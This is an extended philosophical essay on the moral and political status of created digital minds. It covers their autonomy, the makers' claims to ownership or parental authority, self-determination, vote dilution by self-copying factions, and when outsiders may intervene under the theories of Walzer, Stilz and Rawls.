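Bales gives his imagined servants better terms than the workers have. They enjoy serving, can leave at any time and never have to do anything immoral. He argues that designing them this way still impairs their autonomy, partly because all their desires depend on somebody else's. Such a servant wants to vacuum, for example, because a human wants a clean room.

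Bales's other reason concerns where the desires come from. He borrows a story from the philosopher Alfred Mele about Ann, an industrious graduate student, and Beth, whom a dean hypnotizes until she is psychologically just like Ann. Ann seems autonomous and Beth does not. If that is right, autonomy depends partly on how a person came to have their desires, and Petersen cannot assume that a duplicate of a free person is free. Bales still has to explain why human beings, who also did not choose their first desires, are not in Beth's position. On Mele's account, a desire given at creation threatens autonomy when its owner cannot in practice shed it. Human beings may be unable to shed hunger, but they have many other desires they can shed, and a pure servant does not. Bales himself prefers to ask whether whoever shaped the desires respected the person's agency. He thinks makers fail this test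 when they direct a mind entirely towards their own wishes.

Bales replies to the non-identity argument that people can be wronged without being made worse off. A husband who changes his wife's restaurant order to something healthier while she is out of the room may wrong her even if the meal does her no harm. Bales also cites Gregory Kavka's case of a couple who have a child solely to sell it into slavery. Bales thinks this is impermissible even if the child would rather exist as a slave than not at all.

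Eric Schwitzgebel objects that happy servants lack self-respect. His example in *Against Designing “Safe” and “Aligned” AI Persons (Even If They’re Happy)* (2025) is Klara, the artificial companion in a Kazuo Ishiguro novel, who would gladly give her life to modestly improve the life of the girl she serves. Klara recognizes everyone's worth except her own, and Schwitzgebel thinks this is a serious defect even though it causes her no distress. He concedes that classical utilitarians, who count only pleasure and suffering, will probably disagree. In a 2020 paper, he and Mara Garza compared artificial servants with people who choose humble jobs. They argued that the comparison works only if the artificial mind has also had a long time to explore its values and perhaps reject the ones its makers prefer.

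Bartek Chomanski instead faults the makers. According to Schwitzgebel, Chomanski argued in 2019 that creating servile minds shows the vice of manipulativeness, and that this could be so even if the servants kept their autonomy and suffered no net harm. *Can we design artificial persons without being manipulative?* extends the argument to many other kinds of designed persons. These might include the heirs, since their makers intended them to be attached to certain institutions.

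None of these objections gives outsiders much of a reason to use force. Chomanski objects to the makers' attitude, which is a poor ground for war. Bales explicitly asks only whether to create willing servants, and leaves aside how to treat those who already exist. Bostrom and Shulman's rules are also about creation. They say that minds able to judge their own existence should be likely to approve of having been created, but that makers should avoid creating a mind likely to be miserable even if it would approve. This rules out engineering minds to consent to misery, but not creating the contented workers, who approve and are not miserable.

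### Could the fit have failed?

Someone who doubts the workers' testimony but doesn't want to dismiss everyone else's might propose that a people's fit with its institutions is evidence in favour of those institutions only if the fit could have failed.

The reasoning is ordinary probability. Let C mean that a people is contented with its institutions, and G that the institutions are good for it. The strength of contentment as evidence is the ratio

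P(C | G) / P(C | not G),

which compares how likely contentment is under good institutions with how likely it is under bad ones. Suppose, with invented figures, that 90 per cent of peoples with good institutions are contented and 30 per cent of those with bad ones. The ratio is 3, so contentment triples the odds that the institutions are good. If the makers have ensured contentment whatever the institutions are like, both probabilities are 1 and the odds do not change at all.

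This assumes that being good for people is something more than pleasing them. Petersen might object. He thinks fetching is part of a Labrador's well-being because the dog wants to fetch, even though breeders gave it that desire. If the same is true of the workers, their satisfaction is part of what makes their lives go well, and the makers may say so. But the makers still can't claim that the workers have considered and endorsed their institutions, which an argument from self-determination would need.

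The contented workers fail, or nearly fail, the rule. Petersen insists that any real person can reflect on a built-in desire and resist it, as Gandhi resisted hunger. If a few workers might have come to reject service, the contentment of the rest is still weak evidence. It is even weaker if the makers treat discontent as a fault and erase the minds that show it, because outsiders will then meet only contented ones.

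Outsiders need to apply the rule to each mind and also look at how the whole population came about. Bostrom and Shulman's compliant worker, whose copies form an underclass, could have refused the job. But employers who want compliance will hire whichever mind agrees and pay for its copies, so the population was always going to consist of minds that agreed.

Failing the rule takes away the makers' best evidence that the workers' institutions are good for the workers, but it doesn't show that the institutions are bad for them, and Walzer would have foreigners presume a fit even without such evidence. The workers' lack of any say in how the makers govern does count against the presumption, so Walzer's exception for enslavement seems to apply. But he also requires rescuers to adopt the purposes of the people they rescue, and the workers' purpose is to serve their makers. Rescuers who respect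 that purpose have no reason to rescue them, and changing it would be like using the Swedish chemical. Walzer's theory therefore gives outsiders a much weaker case for force here than it does for the prisoners.

The presumption is stronger for the heirs. Their makers designed the first of them to be attached to courts and assemblies, so the attachment alone is poor evidence that these institutions suit them. But the heirs argue about their particular laws and change them, so when a law survives several attempts at repeal, their support for it is better evidence that it suits them. The outsiders object to some of the laws, and that is where the heirs' support counts for most. If some heirs have also proposed abolishing the assemblies and lost the argument, even the designed attachment has been tested to some extent.

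Ordinary upbringing mostly passes as well. Parents and schools try hard to hand down their religion and politics, but children lose their faith, emigrate and join the opposition often enough to show that the training can fail. People's general loyalty to whatever group they grow up in would not pass, because it probably comes from an inborn tendency. As with the heirs, such loyalty is little evidence about a particular state.

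Upbringing can also become so controlling that it fails the rule. In *Brave New World*, which Bales discusses, the authorities show flowers to babies of a servile caste and give them electric shocks so that they grow up disliking nature. A human state that could reliably do this to every child would have no better claim to its people's approval than the workers' makers have to the workers'.

Interveners could abuse the rule by calling any loyal population indoctrinated. They should therefore have to show how the rulers made dissent impossible, using design records or evidence of what happens to those who object. The absence of protest is not enough to show that dissent is impossible, since revolutions can surprise everyone.

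## Whether a society of created minds is a self-governing people

The heirs can cite their support for a law as evidence that it suits them, but they would probably also say that the law is theirs to make. That is a claim of collective self-determination, a group's right to govern itself through institutions it can regard as its own. The United Nations Charter and the two human rights covenants of 1966 ascribe this right to "peoples", but as Stilz (2015) notes in *Decolonization and Self-Determination*, it is hard to say which groups are peoples. Walzer's answer is that a people shares a common life that takes a long time to form, which would exclude any new society of created minds.

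A vote cannot settle who belongs to the "self", because somebody must first decide who may vote. Stilz imagines that in 2011 France had overthrown the Libyan dictator Muammar Qaddafi, annexed Libya and given Libyans the same rights as the French. If France had first held a joint referendum and French voters had carried it, every Libyan would have had a vote, but Libya would have had no separate say. Stilz thinks the annexation would still be wrong.

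The all-affected principle holds that everyone affected by a decision should have a right to take part in making it. It would give the contented workers a vote on most of what their makers decide, but the French could also use it to claim a say in annexing Libya, on the grounds that this affected them too. Stilz, in *Self-Determination and the All-Affected Principle*, also finds problems with it.

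### Three theories

In *A Liberal Theory of International Justice* (2009), the philosophers Andrew Altman and Christopher Heath Wellman ask what a group can do, whatever its history. A group has a right to govern itself if it is willing and able to

- protect its own members against serious and recurrent threats to a decent life, such as torture and arbitrary killing, and
- refrain from imposing such threats on anyone else.

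Altman and Wellman require neither democracy nor a shared culture. To explain how strong the right is, they describe two parents, Jane and Jack, whose neighbours know more about education than they do. The neighbours may not overrule the parents' decisions about schooling, and their better judgement does not even count in favour of doing so. The same applies to foreigners who have better policies than a state that meets the two conditions. A state that fails the conditions has no such protection, and Altman and Wellman think most existing states fail. Outsiders may use force against such a state if the risk to human rights is not disproportionate to the violations they can expect to prevent. This is far more permissive than Walzer's rule.

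Buchanan (2002), in *Political Legitimacy and Democracy*, asks when anyone is morally justified in wielding political power, by which he means trying to monopolize the making and enforcing of law in a territory. He requires a government to

- do a credible job of protecting at least the most basic human rights of everyone over whom it wields power,
- respect those rights in the way it protects them,
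- not have gained power by wrongly deposing a legitimate government, and
- have democratic authorization, wherever institutions make that possible.

According to Stilz, Buchanan argued in a 2004 book that no group has a claim to self-determination against a legitimate state, and that such claims arise mainly as remedies for grave injustice.

Stilz objects that this considers citizens only as beneficiaries of their institutions, when they also want to be the authors of them. Adding the vote does not fully meet her objection. Ireland elected members to the British parliament from 1801, and France gave Algerians full citizenship in the 1950s, but most people still think that both countries were right to seek independence. Her own theory has three conditions:

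- The members already cooperate politically, through a state, a region or representative institutions such as an organized liberation movement.
- Their cooperation is reasonable to value, because it can support institutions that protect each member's most basic rights.
- By and large the members do affirm it, in conditions that leave them free to do otherwise.

Stilz uses "affirming" a state to mean valuing it as a shared project. Albert Einstein reportedly lacked this attitude and compared his allegiance to a government with his dealings with a life insurance company. David Miller objects that requiring people to affirm their regime may turn the theory into voluntarism, which makes authority depend on what people happen to choose. Stilz requires only that a wide majority affirm the state, and she discounts people who would refuse to support any feasible state. She also holds that affirmation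 produced by fear or indoctrination has no moral weight. Neither should affirmation that makers built into created minds without leaving them room to question it.

### Where makers rule and created minds serve

All three theories are about human beings, so applying them here means assuming that a created mind with humanlike capacities has the same basic rights.

The makers of the tormented prisoners may vote, publish and worship freely among themselves, and satisfy all of Stilz's conditions. This would give them a right to govern themselves, but not others. From 1884 until 1908 the Congo was the private property of King Leopold of Belgium. His officials held families hostage until the men brought in their quota of wild rubber, and up to half the population died. The Belgians' right to govern Belgium did not justify this.

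The makers might answer that the Congolese had societies of their own before Leopold arrived, while the prisoners have never lived outside their makers' civilization. But the makers fail Altman and Wellman's test whether or not the prisoners are members of that civilization. If they are, it tortures its own members, and if they are not, the makers are ruling over others, which their right of self-determination does not entitle them to do. Buchanan doesn't need to ask about membership, because his first condition covers everyone under a government's power. He also treats the power of those who run prisons as delegated or permitted by the state, so a civilization could not escape responsibility by leaving its created minds to private owners.

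The makers also cannot defend themselves by arguing that owning minds is central to their values. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Secession* considers white Southerners before the American Civil War, many of whom were committed to slavery. They needed a state of their own to live by this commitment, but that need gave them no claim to one.

Suppose the makers stop the torture, apologize and offer the prisoners full citizenship. Stilz's theory suggests that the prisoners could reasonably refuse. She compares colonized peoples to a wife who may want to leave her formerly alcoholic husband even though he is now sober and kind. The prisoners would have a strong claim to a separate political unit if they still could not affirm the makers' state after a considerable time and were able to build just institutions of their own. They would also need some representative organization, which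 minds kept in cells may never have had a chance to form.

The theories disagree more about the contented workers. Altman and Wellman take Articles 3 to 20 and 25 to 26 of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights as a first approximation of the protections people need. Those articles forbid slavery and include rights to life, to own property and to leave one's country, but not the right to take part in government, which is in Article 21. The makers violate several of these articles. However, Altman and Wellman justify the list by what human beings generally need for a decent life, and a mind that wants only to repair machinery may not need property. Erasing the workers when a better version is ready is harder to excuse, because the makers would have to argue that a worker loses nothing when they erase it.

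On Buchanan's theory, the makers' rule over the workers is illegitimate even if the workers need very little, because the workers have no vote and a civilization this advanced could surely hold elections. Giving the workers the vote would do little to make that rule legitimate if the makers had designed them to vote for it.

The makers lack authority over the workers, but that does not make the workers an oppressed nation. The workers have no representative institutions and do not want any, so they fail Stilz's first condition. Altman and Wellman require a group to be willing to run a state, and the workers are not. Outsiders could say the makers wrong each worker, but could not claim to be restoring the workers' self-government.

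### Where created minds are the citizens

The heirs do much better. If their courts protect everyone's basic rights, they pass Altman and Wellman's test. The outsiders' better ideas about the disputed laws are then as irrelevant as the neighbours' ideas about schooling. If one of those laws allowed torture or slavery, the heirs would fail the test, as a human state would.

Their assemblies probably give them the democratic authorization that Buchanan requires. His condition against usurpation could matter if the heirs had removed their makers by force. But it protects only legitimate governments, so heirs enslaved by their makers would not be usurpers if they overthrew them.

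Stilz would ask whether the heirs freely affirm their institutions, even though they were designed to be attached to them. She looks for a real ability to form and express dissenting views, and the heirs' arguments over their laws suggest they have it. Speaking to Morales-Gálvez in *Territoriality, Sovereignty and Secession*, she adds a condition of rightful occupancy, which protects people's claims to places they do not occupy unjustly. The heirs seem to meet this condition too, because they live on hardware their makers left behind and nobody else has a claim to it.

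The case would change if the makers had left guardians behind. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that exact copies of a committed mind could enforce a constitution permanently. If such guardians annulled every amendment their makers would have disliked, the heirs' assemblies could decide only what the makers had left open. Some human constitutions also contain clauses that nobody may amend, but a human people can ignore or overthrow the judges who enforce them.

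### Copying and the vote

Stilz thinks that a political union can become legitimate even if it began unjustly. American plantation owners overthrew the Hawaiian monarchy in 1893, and the United States annexed the islands five years later. In a referendum in the 1950s, 93 per cent of voters chose statehood. But Native Hawaiians were by then a minority in Hawaii, so the result is open to the same doubt as the imaginary referendum in France and Libya.

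Immigration takes decades to change an electorate. A faction of digital minds could do it much faster by copying itself. Suppose a society has a faction of 1,000 digital minds and a billion other citizens, and everyone has one vote. If each member of the faction makes a million copies of itself, the billion copies and 1,000 originals can together outvote the other citizens by 1,000 votes.

Requiring a larger majority would barely slow the faction. Its numbers pass a billion after twenty doublings, and one more doubling gives it over two-thirds of the vote. Ethiopia's constitution, which the Stanford Encyclopedia cites as an example of a carefully limited right to secede, requires two supermajorities and a waiting period, but a waiting period would only give the faction more time to copy itself.

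The faction might also secede and take territory with it. Wellman allows a majority in one part of a state to secede if it can run a viable state and leave the remainder viable. A faction could fill one installation with its copies and vote to secede. Wellman expects few small groups to be able to run a state, but that is less likely to hold when a group can copy its best administrators.

Stilz recommends plebiscites as evidence of what a people wants, and she looks for high turnout and a majority that lasts over a series of votes. Among human beings, such results show that a great many people have formed an opinion and kept it. The copied faction would easily produce the same results, but a newly made copy votes as its original does, so its vote adds almost nothing to the evidence. The plebiscite would show only that the 1,000 original minds wanted something and had enough hardware to run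 their copies.

It doesn't follow that the copies should have no vote. Stilz reviews several arguments for giving everyone a vote, and they apply differently to copies. Jeremy Waldron bases the right to vote on respect for each person as a "particular intelligence" with a distinct view of justice, which a new copy does not yet have. Thomas Christiano argues that people whose opinions count for nothing may reasonably suspect that others are neglecting their interests. That applies to a copy from its first day, since it has to live under the laws and did not choose how it came to exist. A billion copies without votes would be a subject population, and after thirty years of separate lives they might disagree about a great deal.

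Bostrom and Shulman conclude that once someone can mass-produce minds that reliably support any cause, a society must either modify one-person-one-vote democracy or regulate the creation of such minds. They add that the law might limit the political power of copies made through illegal mass replication. This limit would reduce the incentive to make the copies and contain the effects if someone made them anyway. They think the limit is compatible with the copies having the same moral status as other minds, because practical reasons can justify treating equals differently. They do not recommend a particular voting system.

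Regulating creation seems the better choice, because it prevents the problem before anyone exists who could complain about losing a vote. But whoever controls the permits could use them to keep rival groups small.

Outsiders judging a plebiscite could count the votes twice, once by individual and once by lineage, with an original and all its copies sharing one vote. In the example, the faction wins the first count by 1,000 votes and loses the second by a billion to 1,000. If the two counts agree, the result is good evidence of what the society wants. If they disagree, votes from before the copying are probably a better guide, at least until the copies have had time to form their own opinions.

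### Whether self-rule needs political capacities

Under all three theories, a people should be able to run institutions of some kind. Wild animals cannot, yet Sue Donaldson and Will Kymlicka argue in *Zoopolis* (2011) that wild animal communities have a form of sovereignty, which gives humans a reason to leave them alone. They base this on the animals' ability to meet the challenges of their own lives, such as finding food and raising their young, without human managers. They warn that colonial powers denied the sovereignty of many human peoples by demanding institutions like their own.

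Josh Milburn answers with his "failed state objection". Many wild animals starve, are killed by predators or die soon after birth, and we would not normally defer to a human state that protected its members so badly. According to the summary in *Intervention or Protest* (Garmendia da Trindade and Woodhall 2016), Milburn rejects all three of Donaldson and Kymlicka's replies and concludes that sovereignty either fails to justify non-intervention here or needs to take a more limited form. Eva Meijer, in the same collection, argues that animals already act politically when they resist human beings and influence human institutions. But animals can object to what someone is doing to them without having made any collective decision for outsiders to respect.

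The simulated animals in the disputed programs, if they feel anything, live much as wild animals do. Their makers could not use *Zoopolis* as a defence, because any sovereignty would belong to the animals, and the makers would be violating it by controlling the animals' world.

The argument is more useful for created minds that nobody rules. Suppose the makers of the contented workers died out, and the workers kept repairing the machinery for centuries without an assembly or laws. They would have no government whose decisions outsiders had to respect, but it would still be wrong for another civilization to seize the machinery and use the workers for its own purposes, because they can maintain their way of life without help. This gives them a claim against conquest, but not against rescue if a breakdown began to kill them and they could not repair it.

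## What authority creators have over the minds they make

A conqueror who seized the workers' machinery would have no claim on the workers except force. While the makers are alive, they, unlike the conqueror, can say that the workers would not exist without them. The makers of the tormented prisoners can say the same, and may think it settles the matter.

### From making to owning

Their argument is short:

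1. Whoever makes a thing owns it.
2. The makers made these minds.
3. So the makers own these minds.

To justify torture, they also need a fourth step, that owners may do whatever they like with what they own.

Political philosophers first argued about creators' authority in connection with fathers. *Creation and Authority* (Franklin-Hall, 2012) traces the debate to the Dutch jurist Hugo Grotius, who wrote in 1625 that parents acquire rights over their children by begetting them. The English royalist Sir Robert Filmer used this to defend absolute monarchy. He held that a father's power is naturally unlimited and lifelong, that political power is the same thing, and that therefore nobody is born free. Thomas Hobbes complained that people argued "as if it were self-evident that what I have generated is mine". He based parental power instead on the consent of the helpless child, who submits to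 whoever could otherwise destroy it. Hobbes's argument would not help the makers of minds much, because an invading army that captured their computers could also destroy the minds, and would gain the same authority.

John Locke answered Filmer in the chapter *Of Adam’s Title to Sovereignty by Fatherhood* of his *First Treatise of Government* (1690). He takes up the best argument he has heard on Filmer's side, that fathers have power over their children's lives because they gave them life. He first replies that someone who gives a thing does not always have a right to take it back, which casts doubt on premise 1. He spends longer on premise 2, arguing that a father cannot list the parts of his child's body, explain how the eye works or repair the child if it goes wrong, and that he was probably not thinking about children when he begot it. Locke concludes that only God makes people. He allows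 that someone who really could build a living creature and give it a soul "might indeed have some pretence [claim] to destroy his own workmanship".

The makers of digital minds are much closer to Locke's description of a maker than any father is. An engineer who wrote a digital worker's program formed its parts, knows their uses and can mend them. Franklin-Hall raises this possibility in a footnote and thinks Locke may have been too pessimistic about how much people could come to understand. Makers who trained a mind without understanding the result would fail Locke's test, as fathers do. But it would be strange if only their ignorance of how the mind works stopped them from owning it.

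The libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick objected in 1974 that the test would also deny people ownership of things Locke thinks they own. People who plant and water seeds own the trees, in Locke's view, even though they do not understand how trees grow. Franklin-Hall replies that Nozick has confused creating with producing. In Locke's theology, a creator makes a thing from nothing and fixes its nature and purpose. A producer rearranges existing materials and acquires property only under the creator's rules, which forbid rational beings to own one another. On this reading even the best engineers are producers, though they do fix a worker's purpose, which is a large part of what Locke's God does. This is a good defence of Locke, but anyone who drops the theology needs another reason to exempt persons from premise 1.

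Nozick held that people own themselves, and therefore own their labour and what they make with it. Susan Moller Okin objected in *Justice, Gender, and the Family* (1989) that people are also products, because mothers make them with their own bodies and very little else. If making confers ownership, mothers own the people they make, and nobody starts out owning himself. Andersson (2007), in *An Alleged Contradiction in Nozick’s Entitlement Theory*, denies that this is a strict contradiction, since the theory never says that any self-owners exist. But she agrees that the result is repugnant, and adds that fathers are usually producers too.

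Okin's problem is serious for the makers. If premise 1 applies to persons, the makers belong to their own parents, or to whoever built them, and do not clearly own anything they make. If persons are an exception, so are any created minds that are persons. The makers might reply that they are exempt because nobody designed them, but this would imply that a child whose genes a laboratory had chosen in every detail belongs to the laboratory.

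The philosopher A. John Simmons, whom Andersson quotes, makes an exception for persons. He says labour cannot create property in a being born to govern itself. His examples include parents raising a child, a passer-by saving an accident victim, and a slaver working to capture his victims. However hard the slaver works, he does not come to own the people he captures.

Hicks (2015), in *On Okin's critique of libertarianism*, argues that libertarians can avoid Okin's conclusion only by requiring an involuntary transfer of property. For digital minds, that property would include the hardware they need to run on, which their makers owned before the minds existed. Self-ownership does little to protect a mind if its makers may switch the machine off whenever they like, but forbidding them to do so takes away some control over their property without their consent. It seems fair that they should bear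 this loss, since they chose to start a mind on that machine.

The exception may not cover every moral patient. Nozick connects rights with the capacity to shape one's life by an overall plan. Andersson notes that young children lack this capacity, but she would include them because they have the potential to develop it. The simulated animals in the disputed programs may have neither. The case for protecting them rests on the weakness of the fourth step. Locke thought that even an owner should not destroy what he owns unless some nobler use required it, and most people who accept that dogs can be property also accept that their owners may not torture them.

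### Authority without ownership

The makers could make the weaker claim that they have the authority of parents, who do not own their children but may decide where they live and what they learn. Locke thought parents have this power because children cannot yet look after themselves, and that they must use it for the children's good. Franklin-Hall takes this duty to be one case of a general principle in Locke, that rule over equals must serve the people ruled.

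Philosophers disagree about whose interests justify giving one adult rather than another power over a child. Child-centred accounts base the right to raise a child entirely on what is good for the child. *Sufficientarian Parenting Must be Child-Centered* (2017) describes the resulting question of whether mediocre parents may keep a child when better ones are available, given that children cannot choose their custodians, who have unusual power over them. Parent-centred accounts give weight to what adults gain from being parents. Harry Brighouse and Adam Swift combine the two. They argue that many adults have a strong interest in an intimate relationship with a child they are responsible for raising, so good enough parents may keep a child whom somebody else would raise slightly better. But the parents' authority extends only as far as the child's interests and the relationship require, and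 includes no general right to mould the child as they wish.

Neither kind of account gives the makers of the contented workers much authority over them. If only the workers' good counts, outsiders who would treat them better have a better claim to be in charge. The makers have an interest of their own, but it is in getting machinery repaired, and they can hardly be intimate with billions of workers. Bostrom and Shulman warn that firms and states may lack normal parental sympathies for the digital minds they create, and they think somebody must regulate the creation of minds partly for this reason.

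In a 1980 essay, Joel Feinberg argued that children have a "right to an open future". A small child cannot yet use some rights, such as choosing a religion or an occupation, so adults must hold them in trust until the child can. Parents can violate such a right years in advance. Feinberg discusses Amish parents who wanted to end their children's schooling after the eighth grade, and worries about an education that fits a child for only one way of life. The workers' makers fitted them for only one way of life more thoroughly than any school could. Every upbringing or design closes some futures, so no creator can keep them all open. A more reasonable demand is that a mind be able to examine what it was given and change a good deal of it, as the heirs can.

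Parents' authority also shrinks as children grow up. Grotius divided childhood into three stages. Small children need someone else's reason to guide them, older ones who still live at home must obey in matters that concern the household, and those who have left owe their parents respect but no obedience. A worker that has adult judgement from its first second never passes through the first stage. It may be in something like the second, since it lives on the makers' hardware, which would let them set rules about the hardware but not forbid the worker to leave. According to the Mises Institute's *Friday Philosophy*, even Murray Rothbard, a libertarian who wrote of "homesteading" children, thought that parents are only guardians and that children become full self-owners as soon as they leave home. Makers can't justify designing minds that never mature in order to keep their authority, because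 that authority exists to meet a need and they would be creating the need to preserve it.

Parents do not choose what a child wants, either. A boy who cries before every piano lesson gives his parents evidence they did not create, and they have to take some account of it. The makers of the contented workers never get evidence of this kind.

Parents are also subject to the authority of the state. *Political Parenthood* argues that parenthood is a political office, which the community must set up to treat children justly. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that digital minds may need their own version of child protection services. In *Do No Harm Policy for Minds in Other Substrates*, Ziesche and Yampolskiy (2019) propose that people living in private simulated worlds should have to perceive signs of suffering in the characters around them. If someone ignored the signs, the system could automatically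 stop the harmful activity. These views all assume that somebody has authority over the parent or the owner of the simulation. A civilization's government may be able to restrain private makers, but when the government is itself the maker, there may be no higher authority to restrain it.

### What makers owe

Making a mind may give the maker duties even if it does not give the maker ownership. Schwitzgebel and Garza argue in *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences* that people who create minds with human abilities and feelings owe them more than they owe to human strangers. The creators decided that the mind would exist and largely decided what it would be like, perhaps including how happy it is by default. If it is unhappy, they probably caused that, whereas they usually have not caused a stranger's unhappiness. Chopra (2015), in *Schwitzgebel On Our Moral Duties To Artificial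 Intelligences*, quotes Schwitzgebel's principle that people have a special obligation to clean up messes they helped to make. Witkowski and Schwitzgebel (2024), in *The Ethics of Life as It Could Be*, apply the same idea to artificial life forms and compare the creator with a parent or a pet owner.

Schwitzgebel and Garza also compare the creator with an employer and with a god. They think an employer's obligations are usually too weak a model for a creator's. The comparison with a god fits best when someone runs a simulated world, can alter its inhabitants' minds directly and can undo the past by returning to a saved version. They think such a person probably has a god's obligation to see that the inhabitants do not suffer needlessly.

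This comparison with a god could just as easily support the makers' authority. Locke held that God may dispose of his creatures as he likes because he made them. Schwitzgebel and Garza could answer that running a simulation gives nobody the wisdom or goodness that believers find in God. That seems right, but then the argument depends on the makers' responsibility for what they have caused, and the comparison adds little to it.

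Causing someone to exist does not always bring special duties, though. Andersson holds that a sperm donor who takes no part in the fertilization is not responsible if others neglect the child. An engineer who wrote one component of a million different minds may be in a similar position. Schwitzgebel and Garza stress intentional creation, but they think people who buy an artificial mind, or adopt one from a previous caretaker, take on similar responsibilities. So the duty seems to come at least partly from taking charge of a mind. Schwitzgebel and Garza add that people who knowingly or negligently accept policies that harm their society's artificial minds share responsibility for the harm, so it does not fall only on the engineers.

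Schwitzgebel says that if an artificial mind wants things that are bad for it, its maker is partly to blame and must do something about it. A maker could use this duty as an excuse to rewrite any desire that displeased him, so the duty needs a limit. Walzer's example of the Swedish chemical suggests that the maker should offer the mind help and alternatives, but leave its existing values alone unless it asks for a change.

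A creator's special duty to the minds it makes matters less for outsiders than it seems. Bostrom and Shulman note that a parent has two reasons not to harm her child, the child's moral status and her relationship to it. Outsiders have only the first reason, but the prisoners' moral status makes their torment matter to everyone. The special duty would affect outsiders more after a rescue. If those who adopt a mind take on its maker's duties, a civilization that rescued a billion prisoners would have to run and support them.

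### "They would not exist otherwise"

Makers can also argue in their defence, without claiming ownership, that the workers have lives worth living and would not have existed on any other terms, so none of them has a complaint.

The defence relies on the non-identity problem, which Petersen used to argue that his launderers have not missed better lives as sculptors. Derek Parfit made the problem famous in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) with the case of a fourteen-year-old girl who has a child now instead of waiting and giving a different child a better start. The defence applies the same reasoning to the workers.

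1. An act wrongs someone only if it leaves them worse off than they would otherwise have been.
2. If the makers had not acted as they did, these workers would never have existed.
3. A life worth living is not worse for someone than never existing.
4. So the makers have wronged none of these workers.

Like Petersen, Parfit thought that a choice about whom to create can be open to criticism even if it harms nobody. On this view, outsiders can criticize makers who choose a less happy design when a happier one is available. But there is no victim to rescue, so the criticism is a weak basis for using force.

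The defence does not cover the tormented prisoners, because premise 3 is about lives worth living and a mind in constant agony does not have such a life. Some philosophers think it makes no sense to compare existing with never existing, but makers who took that view could not claim that they benefited a mind by creating it.

Premise 2 is also less secure for software than for children. A human couple who wait a year will have a different child, but makers who wait a year can start the same program, usually in better conditions. If the same mind could have existed without the pain, the makers have left it worse off by causing the pain, and the defence fails even if the mind's life is good on the whole. The defence works only where the makers would have had to design a different mind to avoid the pain.

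The defence also fails to justify what makers do to a mind after creating it. Suppose a worker has had fifty good years and could have fifty more, but its makers erase it. The defence compares fifty years with none, but on the day of the erasure the makers are choosing between fifty years and a hundred for a worker who already exists. Franklin-Hall makes a similar distinction about parents. Having a disease may be a condition of someone's existing at all, but that is very different from giving a parent the power to kill an existing person.

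The makers may reply that they would never have created the worker without the option of erasing it. People defend humanely raised meat in the same way, saying that the rancher would not have given the steer a happy life for any other purpose. Schwitzgebel and Garza are unsure about the steer, but they reject the argument when it is applied to minds like ours. In their example, Ana and Vijay have a son who lives happily until his ninth birthday, when they decide they would rather buy a boat than keep paying for him. Nobody else can easily take him, so they kill him painlessly. They would not have had him if they had known they must support him until he was eighteen. Nobody would accept this excuse, and the makers' excuse has the same form.

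The makers could still warn that they will create fewer workers if outsiders forbid erasure. That may be true, but the ban would not make minds that never exist worse off, so on the makers' own first premise it would not wrong those minds.

### Who may enforce the limits

If makers had unlimited ownership of the minds they made, freeing those minds without the makers' consent would be taking someone else's property. Outsiders would have to buy the minds or persuade the makers to let them go. The arguments for such ownership are poor. On the parental view, makers have some authority over the minds they made, but makers who torture them have exceeded that authority and have probably lost it.

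Even if creators lose their authority over minds they torment, outsiders who intervene don't necessarily gain it. When parents beat a child, a neighbour may break in to stop the beating, but may not take the child home and raise it. A court decides who gets custody, after hearing the parents and perhaps the child. If outsiders are like the neighbour, they may stop the torment and still have no right to govern the minds afterwards.

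Locke argued that in a state of nature, where people have no common judge, anyone may enforce the moral law against those who break it. If that holds between civilizations, any of them may act on behalf of minds held prisoner inside another. But Locke admitted that people are biased judges in their own cases and punish too harshly, and he thought this was a main reason to set up governments. Civilizations with different values would also disagree about what the moral law forbids. One of them might believe it is a crime to create any mind with desires that will go unsatisfied, and would then feel entitled to stop its neighbours from having ordinary children.

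## Human rights as the limit of toleration in Rawls's Law of Peoples

If every civilization enforced its whole moral code on the others, there would be little peace between them. In *The Law of Peoples*, the American philosopher John Rawls (1999) proposes a much shorter code that societies with different values could all accept. He argues that liberal democracies should accept some nonliberal societies as equals, and that outsiders may use force over how a society treats its own population only when that society violates a short list of human rights.

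### What peoples would agree to

Rawls writes about peoples rather than states because states have traditionally claimed two powers that he thinks no government has. These are the power to go to war whenever it suits their interests and the power to treat the population inside their borders as they please. The makers of the tormented prisoners also claim the second power. A liberal people, as Rawls describes it, has a reasonably just democratic government that its citizens control. The citizens share what Mill called "common sympathies", which make them want to live under one government. The people also has a moral character, meaning that it offers other peoples fair terms and keeps to them as long as the others do.

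Rawls uses a thought experiment called the original position twice, first to work out principles of justice for a single society and then to work out the rules between peoples. In the first, imaginary representatives of the citizens choose the principles behind a "veil of ignorance" that hides, among other things, the citizens' religious and moral beliefs, so no representative can rig the principles in favour of one faith. In the second, each representative speaks for a whole liberal people without knowing how large, rich or powerful it is.

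Rawls thinks the international representatives would settle on eight familiar principles. Peoples are free and independent, they are equal, and they keep their treaties. They do not intervene in one another's affairs, they go to war only in self-defence, and they observe limits in how they fight. They honour human rights, and they help peoples whose circumstances prevent them from having decent institutions. Rawls adds that the rule against intervention has to give way to grave human rights violations.

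Rawls then repeats the international agreement for peoples that are "decent" but not liberal, and argues that their representatives would adopt the same eight principles. This matters to his case for toleration because he wants a law that decent peoples could accept for their own reasons, not merely because liberal peoples are stronger.

### Decency and the short list

A decent people pursues its aims abroad through diplomacy and trade. At home, its law secures human rights for its members and imposes duties that they can recognize as moral duties rather than commands backed by force. Its judges and officials sincerely and not unreasonably believe that the law serves a common good, and they are willing to defend it in public. Everyone belongs to some group whose representatives the rulers must consult, and the government must answer dissenters' objections on the merits, even if it rejects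 them.

Rawls's example is Kazanistan, an imaginary Muslim country. Only Muslims may hold the highest offices, but people of other religions can practise their faith without fear and hold senior military commands. Dissent has led to important reforms in the position of women. Rawls does not think Kazanistan is fully just, but he thinks liberal peoples should treat it as a member in good standing of the Society of Peoples.

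The human rights on his list are

- life, including subsistence and security,
- liberty, meaning freedom from slavery, serfdom and forced occupation, and enough liberty of conscience to protect religion and thought,
- personal property, and
- formal equality, which requires the law to treat similar cases alike.

In a footnote, Rawls counts Articles 3 to 18 of the Universal Declaration as human rights proper, subject to some questions of interpretation, and adds the rights protected by the conventions against genocide and apartheid. Article 5 forbids torture, so his list directly covers the prisoners' main complaint, which Walzer's exceptions do not. The list stops just before the articles on free expression, peaceful assembly and taking part in government.

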